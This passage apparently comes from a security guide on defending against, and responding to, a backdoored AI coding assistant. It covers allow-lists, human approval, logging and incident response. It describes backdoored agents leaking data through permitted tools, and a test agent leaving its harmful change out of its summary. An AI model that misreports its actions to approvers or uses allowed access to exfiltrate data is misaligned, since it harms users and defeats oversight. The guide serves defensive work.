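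An allow-list names the addresses the assistant may contact and blocks the rest. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that backdoored agents can steal users' data through the tools they are allowed to use, and noted that strict lists of permitted connections reduce the exposure. The list should be short and enforced outside the container, where the assistant can't edit it. Data can still leave through an approved site that accepts uploads, as the malware JFrog found on Hugging Face showed. For packages, the firm can give the assistant read-only access to an internal copy.

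Approval helps only if people read what they approve. A developer who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so the firm should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside the project, such as publishing a package, changing the build system or pushing to a shared branch. The approval screen should show the actual command and file changes, not just the model's summary, because in NVIDIA's test the agent left its harmful change out of the summary.

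Insecure code is the one harm on the list that needs no special access, since writing code is the assistant's job. Customers should review, test and scan its code as they would a colleague's, and the firm can include a static analyser that runs by default. If the analyser caught half of the planted flaws and a reviewer caught half of the rest, a quarter would still get through, or two or three a day. Having the model review its own code adds little, because the trigger may still be in the text it reads, so a model from another builder is a better reviewer.

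The response to a discovered backdoor depends on logs, although logs don't prevent attacks. Each entry should record the request, the output, the commands run, who approved them and the hash of the model that produced the output. The assistant must not be able to change the log. Because the entries contain customers' code, many customers will want to keep them on their own systems. In that case, the firm should make sure that those customers can search them.

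### Responding to a confirmed find

Now that the engineers have reproduced the effect and are confident the backdoor is real, they should take the following steps in order, though several people can work on different steps at once.

The engineers begin by locating every deployment of the model, including files made from it, such as quantised versions, merged models and further fine-tunes. With the inventory described earlier, they can look up the model by its hash, along with everything derived from it. Without an inventory, they have to search disks, where a hash search will miss converted copies and a name search will miss renamed files.

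Next they withdraw the model. They stop the servers that run it, remove the download, send customers an update that switches the assistant off, and add the model's hash to the loading software's blocklist. They shouldn't delete anything yet. If nobody knows which build scripts fetch the model, one of those scripts may put it back into the product the same night.

The firm can then test the trigger on an earlier version with a known hash, and return to that version if the trigger has no effect. If the backdoor was in the base model, every earlier release built on that model probably has it too, so the firm has to use a different model or leave the feature off. A firm that kept no hashes may have only a file called "previous version" and no way to show that it is the one the engineers approved.

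After withdrawing the model, the firm should replace every password, key and token that the assistant could have read, even if the logs show no theft, and ask customers to do the same. If the firm replaced them while the model was still running, the model could read the new ones. Engineers can identify which credentials to replace from the inventory's record of what each machine can reach. Without that record, they have to replace everything or guess.

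The engineers also need to preserve a copy of the model exactly as it ran, with its adapter, template, settings, serving program and logs. They should copy the disks of affected servers before rebuilding the servers, and keep all the copies where no build can load them. The publisher may delete the original model within hours, so the firm's copy could be the only evidence. If the firm had kept only a converted file and no record of its source, nobody could tell whether the backdoor came from the model's builder or the volunteer who converted it.

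Examining what the model produced usually takes longest. Suppose the model handled a million requests a day for 90 days, and ten each day contained the trigger. A search of the logs would find about 900 requests, and reading the answers at ten minutes each would take one person about four weeks. The engineers should also search for fragments of the trigger, since these often activate the backdoor too, and that will give them more answers to read. They should also check whether anyone used the model's output to train another model. If the firm has no logs, or can't tell which model answered which request, the 900 answers could be anywhere among the 90 million. The customers' best remaining option is then to scan all the code written in those three months.

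The firm must also tell its suppliers and users, and the first warning shouldn't wait until the engineers have read all 900 answers. Customers need the affected hashes and dates, instructions for removing the model and replacing credentials, and a way to find the code it wrote. The builder and the hub need the trigger and the evidence so that they can warn others. The firm shouldn't publish the trigger until most users have removed the model, because anyone who knows it can use it. The law may also set a deadline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning about a vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting, a duty that was set to begin in September 2026. A firm that doesn't know which customers received which model has to warn all of them and can't tell any of them whether they were affected.
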